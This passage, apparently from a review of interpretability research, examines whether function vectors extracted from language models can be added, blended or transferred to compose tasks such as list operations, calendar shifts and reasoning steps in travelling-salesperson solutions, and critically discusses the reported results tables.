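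Within each of those three heads, the information about $k$ takes up only six dimensions. Four of them track the units digit, following patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so they have the same values for 7, 17 and 27. The other two vary slowly and track the tens digit. The vector for adding 17 therefore shares its units part with the vector for adding 27 and its tens part with the vector for adding 12.

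Within this family of tasks, these parts behave like primitives, so the vector for adding 27 should be close to the units part of the vector for adding 17 plus the tens part of the vector for adding 22. But the 30 tasks differ only in a number, and numbers already have a structure that a model can reuse. "Give the opposite" and "name the capital" have no similar structure in common, so the result may not carry over to tasks of different kinds.

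## Adding and subtracting vectors for simple tasks

The vectors for adding 17 and adding 27 share a part, which is not very surprising because the numbers share a digit. In a harder test, Todd and colleagues combined vectors for different operations, such as copying a word from a list and naming a country's capital, and checked whether the combined vector made a model do a new task without any examples of it.

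### The capital of the last country

Todd and colleagues combined vectors for tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model name the capital of the last item.

Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $c$ that all list tasks have in common, a part $s$ for the position and a part $t$ for the operation. Then the combination is

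$$(c + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (c + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (c + s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = c + s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the vector for first-copy is (1, 2, 1), first-capital is (1, 2, 3) and last-copy is (1, −2, 1). The first number is the part common to all three, the second is the position and the third is the operation. Adding first-capital to last-copy and subtracting first-copy gives (1, −2, 3), which has the position of last-copy and the operation of first-capital. Without the subtraction, the result would be (2, 0, 4). The common part would be twice as large, and "first" and "last" would cancel, so the vector would not specify which country to use.

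Todd and colleagues added the calculated vector to prompts that contain only a list, and did the same with a function vector extracted from examples of the new task. These are GPT-J's accuracies on the last item of the list:

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Capitalising | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Capital of a country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
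| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Capitalising the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The sum beat the extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks, although its lead on plurals was only 0.01. On three tasks (capitals, first letters and companies), it also beat the prompt with ten examples. But on four tasks its accuracy was 0.29 or lower. The low score on opposites is partly due to GPT-J itself, which gets only a quarter of them right even with examples. GPT-J's limits don't explain the low scores on past tenses and plurals, where its accuracy with examples is about 0.90.

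Oddly, the sum scores higher than the vector it is supposed to predict. If the parts added up exactly, the two vectors would be identical and would score the same. On capitals the sum scores 0.60 and the other vector 0.15, so they must differ a good deal. One possible reason is that GPT-J does the new task badly from examples, so those examples produce a poor vector, while the simpler tasks produce better ones. This fits capitals but not capitalising, where GPT-J does well with examples and the sum still scores higher.

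The same experiment in two larger models gives a clearer picture:

| Operation on the last item | 13B, ten examples | 13B, extracted | 13B, summed | 70B, ten examples | 70B, extracted | 70B, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Capitalising | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Capital of a country | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
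| English to French | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Present to past | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Singular to plural | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Capitalising the first letter | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In Llama 2 13B, the sum scores higher than the extracted vector on four tasks, matches it on one and scores lower on three. On capitals, the sum's most striking success in GPT-J, the result reverses, with 0.37 for the sum and 0.73 for the extracted vector. In Llama 2 70B, the sum matches or slightly beats the extracted vector on every task, and their scores never differ by more than 0.08, as one would expect if the parts add up. Even there, the sum is limited by how well function vectors work for the operation. For French, both vectors score below 0.20,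 while a prompt with ten examples scores 0.84.

These tables count only right answers, but wrong answers could show which part of the task the sum failed to change. For our list, an answer of "Rome" would mean that the sum had failed to change the position, and "France" would mean that it had failed to change the operation.

### Choosing an item and changing it

Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic may work because the model uses separate mechanisms to choose a word from the context and to transform it, and one vector could trigger both.

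This is a narrower claim than "tasks are sums of parts", because all eight sums make the same change of position, from the first item to the last. The wider collection of tasks also includes prompts where the model must pick an item by its kind, such as the one fruit in a list of animals, but the tables contain no sums with these. If the part for choosing an item is reusable, it should work there too, and one could build "the plural of the fruit" from "copy the fruit" and "the plural of the first item".

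The list tasks are also unusually easy to specify by adding vectors, because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Picking France and naming its capital gives Paris, and so does naming all five capitals and picking the last. A vector that contains "last" and "capital" without encoding their order therefore specifies the task completely.

### When the order matters

Many pairs of functions are different. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on tasks that chain two functions, such as adding 10 to a number and then doubling it. From 699 this leads to 709 and then 1418. If the doubling comes first, the steps lead to 1398 and then 1408. But vector addition gives the same result in either order:

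$$v_{\text{add 10}} + v_{\text{double}} = v_{\text{double}} + v_{\text{add 10}}$$

So a model that receives the sum receives exactly the same numbers whichever of the two tasks the researchers have in mind. It can be right about 699 for one of them at most. Two more of their tasks have the same property:

| Start | First function | Second function | In this order | In the other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
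| 699 | Add 10 | Double | 1418 | 1408 |
| 891 | Take the remainder after dividing by 20 | Double | 22 | 2 |
| responsible | Drop the last letter | Reverse | lbisnopser | elbisnopse |

*Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) raised the same objection to representing a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, since "John drank wine" and "Wine drank John" would then have the same meaning. One proposed remedy was to weight each word's vector by its position in the sentence. Task vectors could be weighted in the same way, since $2u + v$ is not $u + 2v$. But this would work only if the later layers did the task with the larger weight first, and the evidence suggests that scaling has a different effect. Da Silva and colleagues multiplied function vectors by factors of up to 64 to make the model do the same task more reliably.

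Repeating a task raises the same problem. Applying "give the opposite" twice to "clean" should produce "clean" again. But adding the vector for opposites twice is the same as adding one vector of double the length, which probably pushes the model harder towards "dirty".

Not every chain has this problem. In another of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the model has to find a book's author and then the author's year of birth. Only one order makes sense, because a year of birth has no author. "Give the opposite, then translate into Spanish" gives the same result in either order: "bogus" leads to "auténtico" either through "authentic" or through the Spanish for "bogus". The order argument is therefore decisive only when the functions take and return the same kind of thing and swapping them changes the result.

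It also applies only to vectors added at the same place. If researchers add $u$ at layer 9 and $v$ at layer 15, only $u$ affects the layers in between, so swapping the two could change the answer. Pham and colleagues' distributed injection adds each head's output at that head's layer, but their tasks were single instructions, which did not test order.

A multiplication can have the same blind spot as a sum. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replaced the added vector with a conceptor, a matrix that multiplies the hidden state. It keeps the directions in which a task's hidden states are large and shrinks the others. They combined the conceptors $C_1$ and $C_2$ of two tasks with the formula

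$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For a single direction the matrices reduce to numbers between 0 and 1. If both tasks keep 0.9 of a direction, the combination keeps $1/(1.11 + 1.11 - 1)$, or about 0.82. If one keeps 0.9 and the other 0.1, it keeps about 0.10. The combination thus keeps what both tasks keep.

On three combined tasks in GPT-J, this combination did better than averaging the two tasks' vectors. On one of them, which combined English-to-French translation with opposites, it also did better than a vector taken directly from examples of the combined task. But swapping $C_1$ and $C_2$ doesn't change the formula, so this combination can't specify the order of the tasks either. If each task's vector is the sum of a part common to both tasks and a part specific to that task, averaging keeps the common part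 at full strength but halves each specific part. Postmus and Abreu tuned the injection strength, which could partly make up for this.

Even where order is no obstacle, a sum may fail because the model cannot do the combined task. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of each combined task and had them answer without writing out steps. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100% of the cases where it could do every step separately. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the model with 1 billion weights to 39% for the one with 405 billion, with nearly all of the drop occurring below 70 billion.

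When models succeed at a two-step task, they don't always go through the middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B and found that a word's English opposite appeared in the hidden state before the Spanish translation of that opposite. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. In 82% of the examples across tasks, the signal for the middle step was either clearly present or nearly absent. The lens can miss things, but if the model goes straight from the film to the year, there is no reason to expect its representation of that task to resemble a sum of "director of" and "born in".

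### Two tasks at once

Adding vectors for two tasks could also produce something other than a chain. For example, if the query is "clean" and the vectors are for opposites and English-to-French translation, a chain would give "sale", French for "dirty". The model might instead split its probability between "dirty" and "propre", the answers to the two separate tasks.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, showed that models do this when a prompt mixes examples of several tasks. One of their prompts had 20 examples each of four ways to give the sum of two numbers: in digits, or in English, French or Spanish words. For "91 + 83 →", Llama 3 70B gave one of the right answers a probability of 52% and the other three between 11 and 22%, which leaves only about 2% for everything else. They describe this as a weighted average over tasks $t$:

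$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_t P(\text{output} \mid t, \text{prompt})\; P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the model puts 0.75 on opposites and 0.25 on French, and would do each task perfectly, then "dirty" gets 0.75 and "propre" 0.25.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, with only one such task in each prompt. They then gave it prompts that mixed examples of "add 2" and "add 6". The model divided its probability between $x + 2$ and $x + 6$, roughly in proportion to the number of examples of each. Averaging the tasks would have given $x + 4$, and chaining them would have given $x + 8$.

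To find out whether task vectors behave in the same way, they took Hendel and colleagues' kind of vector for two tasks in Llama 3 8B and injected a blend:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda) v_2$$

In one pair of tasks, the model copied either the first or the second of two items. In another, it translated a number into German or Italian. As $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1, the probability shifted from one task's answer to the other's, and at intermediate values it was split between the two. So a blend of vectors can reproduce a mixture of tasks.

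Blending the vectors works less well than using a mixed prompt. The blended vectors put more probability on irrelevant outputs, and the shares followed $\lambda$ less closely. In the translation pair, the irrelevant outputs together took a large share, although the German and Italian answers were usually still the two most probable. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending is sufficient for the effect but doesn't fully explain it. They also plotted vectors from mixed prompts, which lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly where the proportions of examples would put them. The plot is weaker evidence because they chose its two axes to separate the tasks, and the vectors could differ in all the other directions.

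Mixing and chaining use almost the same arithmetic. Perhaps vectors chain when each affects a different property of the answer and mix when both affect the same one. "Opposite" and "French" are compatible because one changes the meaning and the other the language. The sum of trained vectors that turned "actor" into "actrice" also joined compatible tasks. But a number cannot be in German and Italian at once, so the only sensible response to those two vectors is to divide the probability between the languages. The letter-case result of Dong and colleagues also fits. A vector from a prompt that mixed both directions gave the right letter in a more or less random case, as a blend of two competing tasks would.

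Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, used blends to reach a single answer to a new task. Their tasks were analogies such as "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?" They prepared vectors for 118 relations and improved each one by training it on a small set of word pairs. For a new analogy, they injected each vector in turn with the query "nose" and recorded how probable the model found "scent". Relations that made it probable got more weight in the blend:

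$$v = \sum_z w_z v_z, \qquad w = A\,\sigma(p) + b$$

Here $p$ lists the probabilities for all relations $z$, $\sigma$ rescales them to sum to one, and $A$ and $b$ are numbers learned from 2,430 other analogies. They then injected $v$ while the model processed the query "antenna". Blends markedly improved performance on two difficult sets of analogies, one of them from the SAT, an American college entrance test. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method to spatial relations between objects in images and builds a vector for an untrained relation from one example.

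This is a fairer prediction than a sum with weights tuned on the new task, because one example pair sets the weights. It still differs from making "last-capital", because the method describes a new relation as a blend of familiar ones and does not apply one relation after another. With 118 relations in the pool, many new ones will have a close neighbour, and one vector from the pool might already produce much of the effect.

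### Adding months

Shifts along the calendar should be the ideal case for vector arithmetic, because the rules are known exactly. Three months later and then four months later is seven months later, in either order. If the vectors followed this rule by addition, then for any shifts $a$ and $b$

$$v_{a+b} = v_a + v_b - v_0$$

where subtracting $v_0$, the vector for no shift, keeps the common part from appearing twice. But the calendar is a cycle, and that makes the rule impossible to satisfy exactly. Let $d = v_1 - v_0$. Repeating the rule gives $v_k = v_0 + kd$, and hence

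$$v_{12} = v_0 + 12d$$

If the vector for a shift of $k$ months were exactly $v_k = v_0 + kd$, all twelve vectors would be identical. A shift of twelve months is the same task as no shift, so $v_{12} = v_0$ and $d = 0$. The rule could still hold roughly for short shifts, or later layers might respond the same way to different vectors.

Since models often represent the months as points on a circle, the shift vectors might lie on a circle too, with 30 degrees for each month. Adding them would also fail. The vectors for three and four months would point to 90 and 120 degrees. Their sum would point to 105 degrees, the direction for three and a half months, instead of 210 degrees, the direction for seven. To chain two shifts, a model would have to add the angles instead of the vectors. The same applies to the repeating patterns that Hu and colleagues found for the units digit. Their vector for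 adding 27 may well be a units part plus a tens part, but this doesn't mean that the vectors for adding 3 and adding 4 sum to the vector for adding 7.

The forum post on month shifts in Llama 3.2 3B, which described vectors with the wrong function, began as a search for this circle. The researchers extracted vectors for twelve shifts in two ways, by summing attention head outputs and from the full hidden state. They found no circle with either method, and a test for an open spiral was inconclusive. Between 80 and 95% of each vector was common to all twelve, and the small remainder depended on the shift. This remainder was not just extraction noise, because vectors for different shifts differed 9 to 16 times more than two extractions of the same vector did. The researchers did not test whether the vectors for three and four months add up to the one for seven.

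They found no circle, but a control produced another result. A circle could have come from the months in the examples rather than the shifts, so they repeated the extraction with prompts that used only some of the months. With the fewest months, the extracted vectors passed the usual checks but almost always gave a neighbouring month.

To measure the problem, the researchers looked at the output of each injection. They scored +1 for the correct month and −1 for a month next to the one in the query, and averaged the scores. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11 months, where the two outcomes are hard to tell apart. The table also has the average number of different months in a prompt and the model's accuracy with examples on its weakest shift:

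| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, weakest shift | Average score with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

When the examples used fewer different months, the model did better on them but the vectors did worse. None of 672 combinations of layer and strength corrected a wrong vector. The vectors failed even on familiar months, as the September-to-December vectors always produced a neighbouring month when the query was one of those four.

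The post suggests that a few repeated examples leave the task underdetermined, so the model settles on a familiar one, but this explanation seems incomplete. A single pair such as "September → December" fixes the shift at three months, and the model answered correctly for months that were not in the examples. So the model had the right shift somewhere when it processed the prompt, but the summed heads didn't carry it. Perhaps other heads did, or the information about the shift never reached the last token in a form that averaging preserves.

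The wrong answers were almost evenly divided between the month before and the month after, as they should be for a blend of "next" and "previous". Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for both tasks. With the one for "previous", GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Saturday", "December" with "November" and "seven" with "six". Adding the two vectors would test whether addition chains tasks, in which case the model would repeat the query, or mixes them, in which case it would name one neighbour or the other. The September-to-December vectors suggest mixing, but they came from a different model and were not made by adding "next" and "previous".

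On the full set of months, where the score was +0.35, even the best shift vectors often produced the wrong month, and the vectors from full hidden states did not steer the model at all for the middle shifts. Testing whether shifts add up would require better vectors.

### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

Todd and colleagues' formula takes the difference between two task vectors and adds it to a third. Subtracting the first-copy vector from the first-capital vector leaves the change from copying an item to naming its capital. Adding that change to the last-copy vector should produce a vector for naming the capital of the last item. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested such a change across different sets of symbols, with the hypotheses, controls and statistical tests fixed in advance.

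The model was the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. The three sets of symbols were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the sixteen strings of four binary digits. The operations on each set were next item, previous item and mirror image (0 becomes 15, 1 becomes 14, and so on). The sequences wrap around, so the item after 15 is 0.

Shan computed the difference separately for every input. For an input $x$ in the first set, operations $A$ and $B$, and the hidden state $h$ at the point where the answer begins,

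$$\Delta(x) = h(B, x) - h(A, x)$$

and added it to the hidden state for operation $A$ on a different input in the second set. With the number 3, for example, the model runs once on "previous" and once on "next", and the difference between the two hidden states should represent the change from one to the other. Shan then asked for the letter after "i", which is "j", and added the difference. If the change carries over, the model should move towards "h". The letter always stood five places further along its sequence than the number did in its own, so a match couldn't come from the two items having the same position.

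Success is the share of the gap that the injection closes. A value of 0 means that the injection does not change the model's preference between "h" and "j", and 1 means that the model favours "h" over "j" as strongly as when the prompt asks for the previous letter. Shan compared the result with the effects of random vectors of the same length and of difference vectors from the wrong pair of operations.

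The 36 candidates combined two wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six changes of operation. Each had to pass on one set of prompts and then on a second set that Shan kept out of the analysis until the choice of layers was final. Only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in the more explicit wording, passed both times. On the second set, it closed 55% of the gap, compared with about 3% for random vectors and about 29% for the wrong operation.

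One success in 36 candidates sounds worse than it is, because few candidates qualified for the test. To qualify, a candidate had to involve operations that the model could do almost without error, and only 12 met this standard on the first set of prompts and six on the second. Three of those six passed the second round, and two of the three were the same change between the same symbols, worded differently. For the other 30 candidates, the evidence is mostly missing rather than negative.

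The figure for the wrong operation is more troubling because about half of the effect doesn't depend on using the right change. Part of the difference may therefore be a general push away from the original answer. The part specific to the operation was also uneven, though a reusable part ought to work about equally well in both directions. The right change beat the wrong one by 37 percentage points when Shan moved it from numbers to letters, but by only 16 points in the other direction.

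Shan also repeated the winning case with different intervention software and got the same numbers. This rules out a programming error in one of the tools, but it adds no new model or data. Because each difference came from one input, the result supports a weaker idea than a function vector for "previous". An operation on numbers may be regularly related to the same operation on letters, without a single vector representing the operation for every input.

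## Adding vectors for steps of multi-step reasoning

In all the vector sums so far, the model had to answer within a few tokens, so one vector had to specify the whole task. A model that writes out its reasoning can do the steps one at a time and keep the intermediate results in the text, so the order of the steps is less of a problem. Lippl and colleagues looked for a vector for each kind of step in such reasoning and tested whether adding the vectors combines the steps.

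Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One of their prompts gives the distances between six cities, numbered 0 to 5. A simple strategy, the nearest-neighbour heuristic, always moves to the closest city not yet visited. From city 0 it goes to city 5 (37 away), then to 4 (26), 1 (28), 3 (27) and 2 (32), and returns to 0 (45), for a total distance of 195. This is the shortest of the 60 possible round trips, but the heuristic often fails to find the shortest one.

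The main models were Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning usually starts with the nearest-neighbour route from city 0 and then tries to improve it by reordering the cities. Phi-4 either works through all the routes or guesses one. The other tasks were logic puzzles, competition mathematics (the AIME, an American contest) and finding a path through a network of rooms.

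### Sorting the steps of a reasoning trace

Lippl and colleagues ran Phi-4 on complete written solutions and recorded the hidden state at layer 17 of 40 for every token. They then sorted the states into 50 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that starts from 50 provisional centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until the clusters settle. This keeps the total squared distance to the centres small:

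$$\sum_t \lVert h_t - \mu_{c(t)} \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and $\mu_{c(t)}$ is the centre of its cluster.

The travelling-salesperson clusters behind the main results came from Phi-4's hidden states on five solutions that Phi-4-Reasoning had written. They therefore describe how Phi-4 represents the reasoning of a closely related model, which may differ from how either model represents its own.

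The researchers labelled clusters by looking at their tokens in context. They also automated this by giving GPT-4o 50 tokens from each cluster, with the 15 tokens before and after each one, and asking for a label of at most ten words. Tokens in one cluster occur where Phi-4-Reasoning picks the closest city, those in another just before it proposes a new route, and those in a third where it starts to add up a route's length. Eight of the 46 clusters they labelled reflect punctuation, city names and other features of the text rather than steps in the reasoning.

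Some clusters seem to follow the computation and not just the words. In a separate clustering of solutions by both models, one cluster occurs in "44 (0 to 1) + 36 (1 to 2)" but not in "0 → 5 = 37, 5 → 3 = 31". Both formats give distances between cities, but in the first the model has to work out the next two cities before it can look up their distance, while in the second it has just written them down.

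The clusters also allow a comparison between models. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the shares of tokens that two sets of solutions have in cluster $i$, the difference for that cluster is

$$\frac{(f_i - g_i)^2}{f_i + g_i}$$

with a sign to show which share is larger. A cluster with 6% of the tokens in one set and 2% in the other scores 0.02. In problems with nine cities, clusters for comparing and rearranging routes were more common in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions, and clusters for trying every route were more common in Phi-4's.

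### A vector for each kind of step

To get a vector for a cluster $c$, Lippl and colleagues averaged what a fixed set of attention heads $\mathcal{A}$ writes at the cluster's tokens, and then averaged over the heads:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \operatorname{mean}_{t \in c}\; a_{\ell j}(t)$$

They call this a primitive vector. It uses 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 heads, chosen for having the largest average indirect effect on the six simple tasks that Todd and colleagues used, such as opposites and plurals. Averaging the heads' outputs instead of summing them changes only the vector's length. The experiment therefore tests whether heads selected for one-word answers also carry information about steps in long solutions.

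They added the vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, at every token the model generated. For the six vectors in the main comparison, the model's answer already contained some randomly generated routes, so it had something to compare and measure. The researchers counted six behaviours:

- the share of routes that follow the nearest-neighbour heuristic
- the number of different valid routes
- how soon the model first adds up distances
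- how soon it gives its final answer
- the number of words about verification
- the number of words about comparison

For each behaviour, the table shows the vector that changed it most, at that vector's best layer and strength. Changes are relative to a run without the vector, so a 56% rise in the share of nearest-neighbour routes would take it from 20% to about 31%. For the two behaviours measured by timing, a negative figure means the behaviour came earlier.

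| Vector | Behaviour | Best layer and strength | Same, minus the effect at the output layer | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56% | +33% | +1% |
| New route | Number of routes | +144% | +74% | +58% |
| Compute distance | First distance sum | −87% | −45% | −86% |
| Final answer | Final answer | −82% | −64% | −61% |
| Compare or verify, 1 | Comparison words | +1,104% | +1,060% | +31% |
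| Compare or verify, 2 | Verification words | +707% | +516% | −26% |

The first column of figures gives the largest effect Lippl and colleagues found for each pair of vector and behaviour across six layers and a range of strengths. By that measure, every behaviour responded most to a vector with a relevant label. Subtracting the distance vector made the model less likely to add up distances, the opposite of the effect of adding it.

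The second column of figures is a test of whether a vector merely makes certain words more likely. Such a vector should work just as well at the output layer, so the researchers subtracted the largest effect they could get there. Every vector kept a substantial effect, but the nearest-neighbour, new-route and distance vectors lost between 40 and 50% of theirs, so much of what they do could come from making certain words more likely.

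In the last column, where the layer and strength are held constant, two of the six vectors no longer work. Lippl and colleagues count only the nearest-neighbour vector as an exception and note that it works better in slightly earlier layers. But the second comparison vector also reduced verification and comparison words at this setting, and no vector increased verification words. The large gains for those vectors appear to need a carefully chosen layer and strength.

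### Side effects of the vectors

The vectors also changed behaviours with no obvious connection to them. At its best settings, the nearest-neighbour vector raised the number of routes by 72% and the number of comparison words by 126%. The behaviour increased in 34 of the 36 pairs of vector and behaviour. Taking the maximum over many settings explains part of this, since even a vector with no real effect will produce a small increase at some setting. Another possible reason is that the recipe subtracts nothing from the averages, so all the vectors contain whatever the 35 heads write at every token of a written solution, and that shared part could encourage reasoning in general.

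Lippl and colleagues also fixed each vector at the setting that most increased its own behaviour and then measured the other five behaviours. At these settings, the side effects were mostly reductions. The distance vector eliminated new routes, and the new-route vector cut verification words by 94% and comparison words by 83%. They describe the vectors as much better separated in this analysis, which is fair, but the model also seems to be stuck on one step. This is unsurprising, because solving the problem requires the model to move from one step to the next, and a vector that is the same at every token cannot indicate when to do so.

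At that setting, the nearest-neighbour vector made the first distance sum appear 35% earlier, while the distance vector did not increase nearest-neighbour routes. Lippl and colleagues suggest that each step makes the step that usually follows it more likely, since the model normally measures a route after proposing it. This may be right, but the model proposed no new routes at all when the distance vector was added, so it could not have proposed nearest-neighbour ones.

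The measures are rather crude for some behaviours. A model that repeats "let me check" scores highly on verification whether or not it checks anything. The distance measure counts any sum of several numbers, even if the sum is wrong. The final-answer measure is better because it requires a readable answer containing a valid route. The final-answer vector made such an answer appear 62% earlier, so it does more than make the model write the tag that introduces an answer. However, the model generated only about 500 tokens, often too few for a full solution, so the experiments measured which steps appeared and not whether the routes got shorter.

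They also repeated Todd and colleagues' test of rebuilding each vector from its 100 leading words. The rebuilt nearest-neighbour vector had an effect of 21%, compared with 56% for the original, and the rebuilt final-answer vector brought the answer forward by 16% instead of 82%. But the rebuilt comparison vector increased the number of comparison words by 2,459%, more than double the effect of the original, though a vector built from comparison words can easily increase their count.

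### The end node with the larger reward

The test of addition uses short artificial tasks instead of steps from written solutions. In the first task, the model sees a path such as "T-P-Q-V" and has to name its last node, V. In the second, it sees two nodes with rewards, "M:100 vs S:44", and has to name the one with the larger reward, M. The combined task gives two paths and asks for the end node with the larger reward:

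- Path 1 is B-O-Q-D-A, with rewards A:65 and Y:75.
- Path 2 is C-W-V, with rewards V:15 and Y:45.

The end nodes are A, with a reward of 65, and V, with 15, so the answer is A. Y has the largest reward but isn't on either path. A model that only compared rewards would probably output Y, and one that only identified end nodes could output A or V.

Lippl and colleagues extracted a function vector for each simple task and added the two. Given the sum, Llama 3 8B did the combined task about as well without examples as it did with them. This result goes further than the sums on lists in one respect, because neither vector represents a change of position or a change to a single word.

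The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. The researchers also tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and found that overall, adding vectors works in some models but not in others. They suggest that different models may combine operations differently. The result for Phi-4-Reasoning fits poorly with the broader claim that further training improved its ability to combine primitives, but the evidence for that claim comes mainly from the order and frequency of steps in its solutions, not from adding vectors.

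Even in Llama 3 8B, the sum may work without the model first finding the end nodes and then comparing their rewards. Suppose that each vector simply makes some nodes more likely, with these invented scores:

| Vector | A | V | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| End node | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Larger reward | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Sum | +5 | +3 | +3 |

Neither vector singles out A by itself, but their sum does. The two preferences add up at the output, and no step depends on the result of another. This would still be a useful combination, and it resembles how the heads Ye and colleagues studied together favour the next number. But it would fail for a task whose second step needs the first step's result, such as adding 10 and then doubling.

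The end-node vector alone could get about half the answers right if the model chose between the two end nodes at random, so the sum must score well above half to show that the reward vector contributes. Unlike the sums on list tasks, this one has no subtraction, so whatever the two vectors share, such as the signal to answer with one node, is added twice. Doubling either vector alone would show how much of the gain comes from this.

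### Moving a vector into a longer solution

Lippl and colleagues tested whether vectors extracted from short examples also work on longer prompts. They extracted vectors for naming the first or last node of a path, using paths of three to six nodes. They then stopped the model partway through a travelling-salesperson solution, just after it had written a route, and added one of the vectors while it wrote the next 20 tokens. They excluded routes that start and end in the same city. With the first-node vector, the next city the model mentioned was more often the first city of the route, and with the last-node vector it was more often the last.

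This is the study's most convincing evidence that a vector can be reused. The examples and the solution have very little in common, the two vectors are predicted to have opposite effects, and the measure would detect a vector that only encouraged the model to mention a city. However, the operation is very small, and the model did not have to use the city it named.

A second test of transfer used four vectors from clusters in the mathematics problems, for solving equations, verifying, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning. Injecting each vector into Phi-4 at layer 17 while it worked on the travelling salesperson problem significantly increased both the number of routes and the share of nearest-neighbour routes, making its solutions more like those of Phi-4-Reasoning. But all four vectors had much the same effect, and solving equations has no particular connection with nearest-neighbour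 routes. A general shift towards more careful working would explain this at least as well as the transfer of four separate operations.

Lippl and colleagues define successful transfer by two conditions. Injecting the vector $v$ into the hidden state $h$ of another task should increase the state's activation along $v$, and it should increase the behaviour associated with $v$. At the layer of the injection, the first condition holds automatically, since

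$$v \cdot (h + \alpha v) = v \cdot h + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

is larger than $v \cdot h$ for any positive $\alpha$. The evidence therefore has to come from the behaviour, and for the equation vector the researchers measured a behaviour that belongs to a different step.

### When a step counts as a primitive

Lippl and colleagues count a cluster as a primitive only when injecting its vector reliably brings about the operation that its label describes. This requirement is sensible because a label can be wrong. For example, GPT-4o labelled one of the comparison clusters "Proposed alternative routes", but the cluster consists mostly of tokens that give a route's total length. The researchers noticed that a check or comparison often followed these tokens, and guessed that the cluster prompts the model to verify its work. Injecting its vector increased verification words by up to 655%.

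The criterion contrasts with the approach of Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) in *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, a study of path-finding in Llama 3.1 8B with several of the same researchers. They started with known algorithms, such as breadth-first search, which explores all rooms one step away before going further, and looked for evidence of them inside the model. They could have found no such evidence, whereas clustering always produces clusters, which researchers then name. In the network of rooms, clustering produced a cluster for breadth-first search in Phi-4, but it occurs where Phi-4 writes that it is planning or doing such a search. That is weaker evidence of an algorithm than finding the search in the activations of a model that doesn't mention it.

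Causal induction does not settle how large a primitive should be. Lippl and colleagues' standard example of a minimal operation is finding the nearest city, but this involves looking up several distances, comparing them and excluding cities already visited. Their own clusters include one for looking up a distance, so the nearest-neighbour step is not minimal even by their results. At the other extreme, persona vectors are directions that control a model's whole manner, and a purely causal criterion would count these as primitives too. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, co-written by one of AlgoTrace's researchers, instead treats a persona as making some primitives more likely than others. Injection alone cannot distinguish a persona in this sense from a primitive.

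The same paper also requires the primitives to form a minimal set that generates all the needed behaviour when combined. This could in principle determine their size, since an operation that others can produce would not belong in the set. But the smallest set may not be the most useful. Starting from 0, "add one" generates every whole number but takes 100 steps to reach 100, while adding "double" to the set cuts this to nine. Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes involved the same trade-off between a short list of parts and short descriptions. A model could well store "find the nearest neighbour" as one operation because it is needed often, and still be able to do the parts separately.

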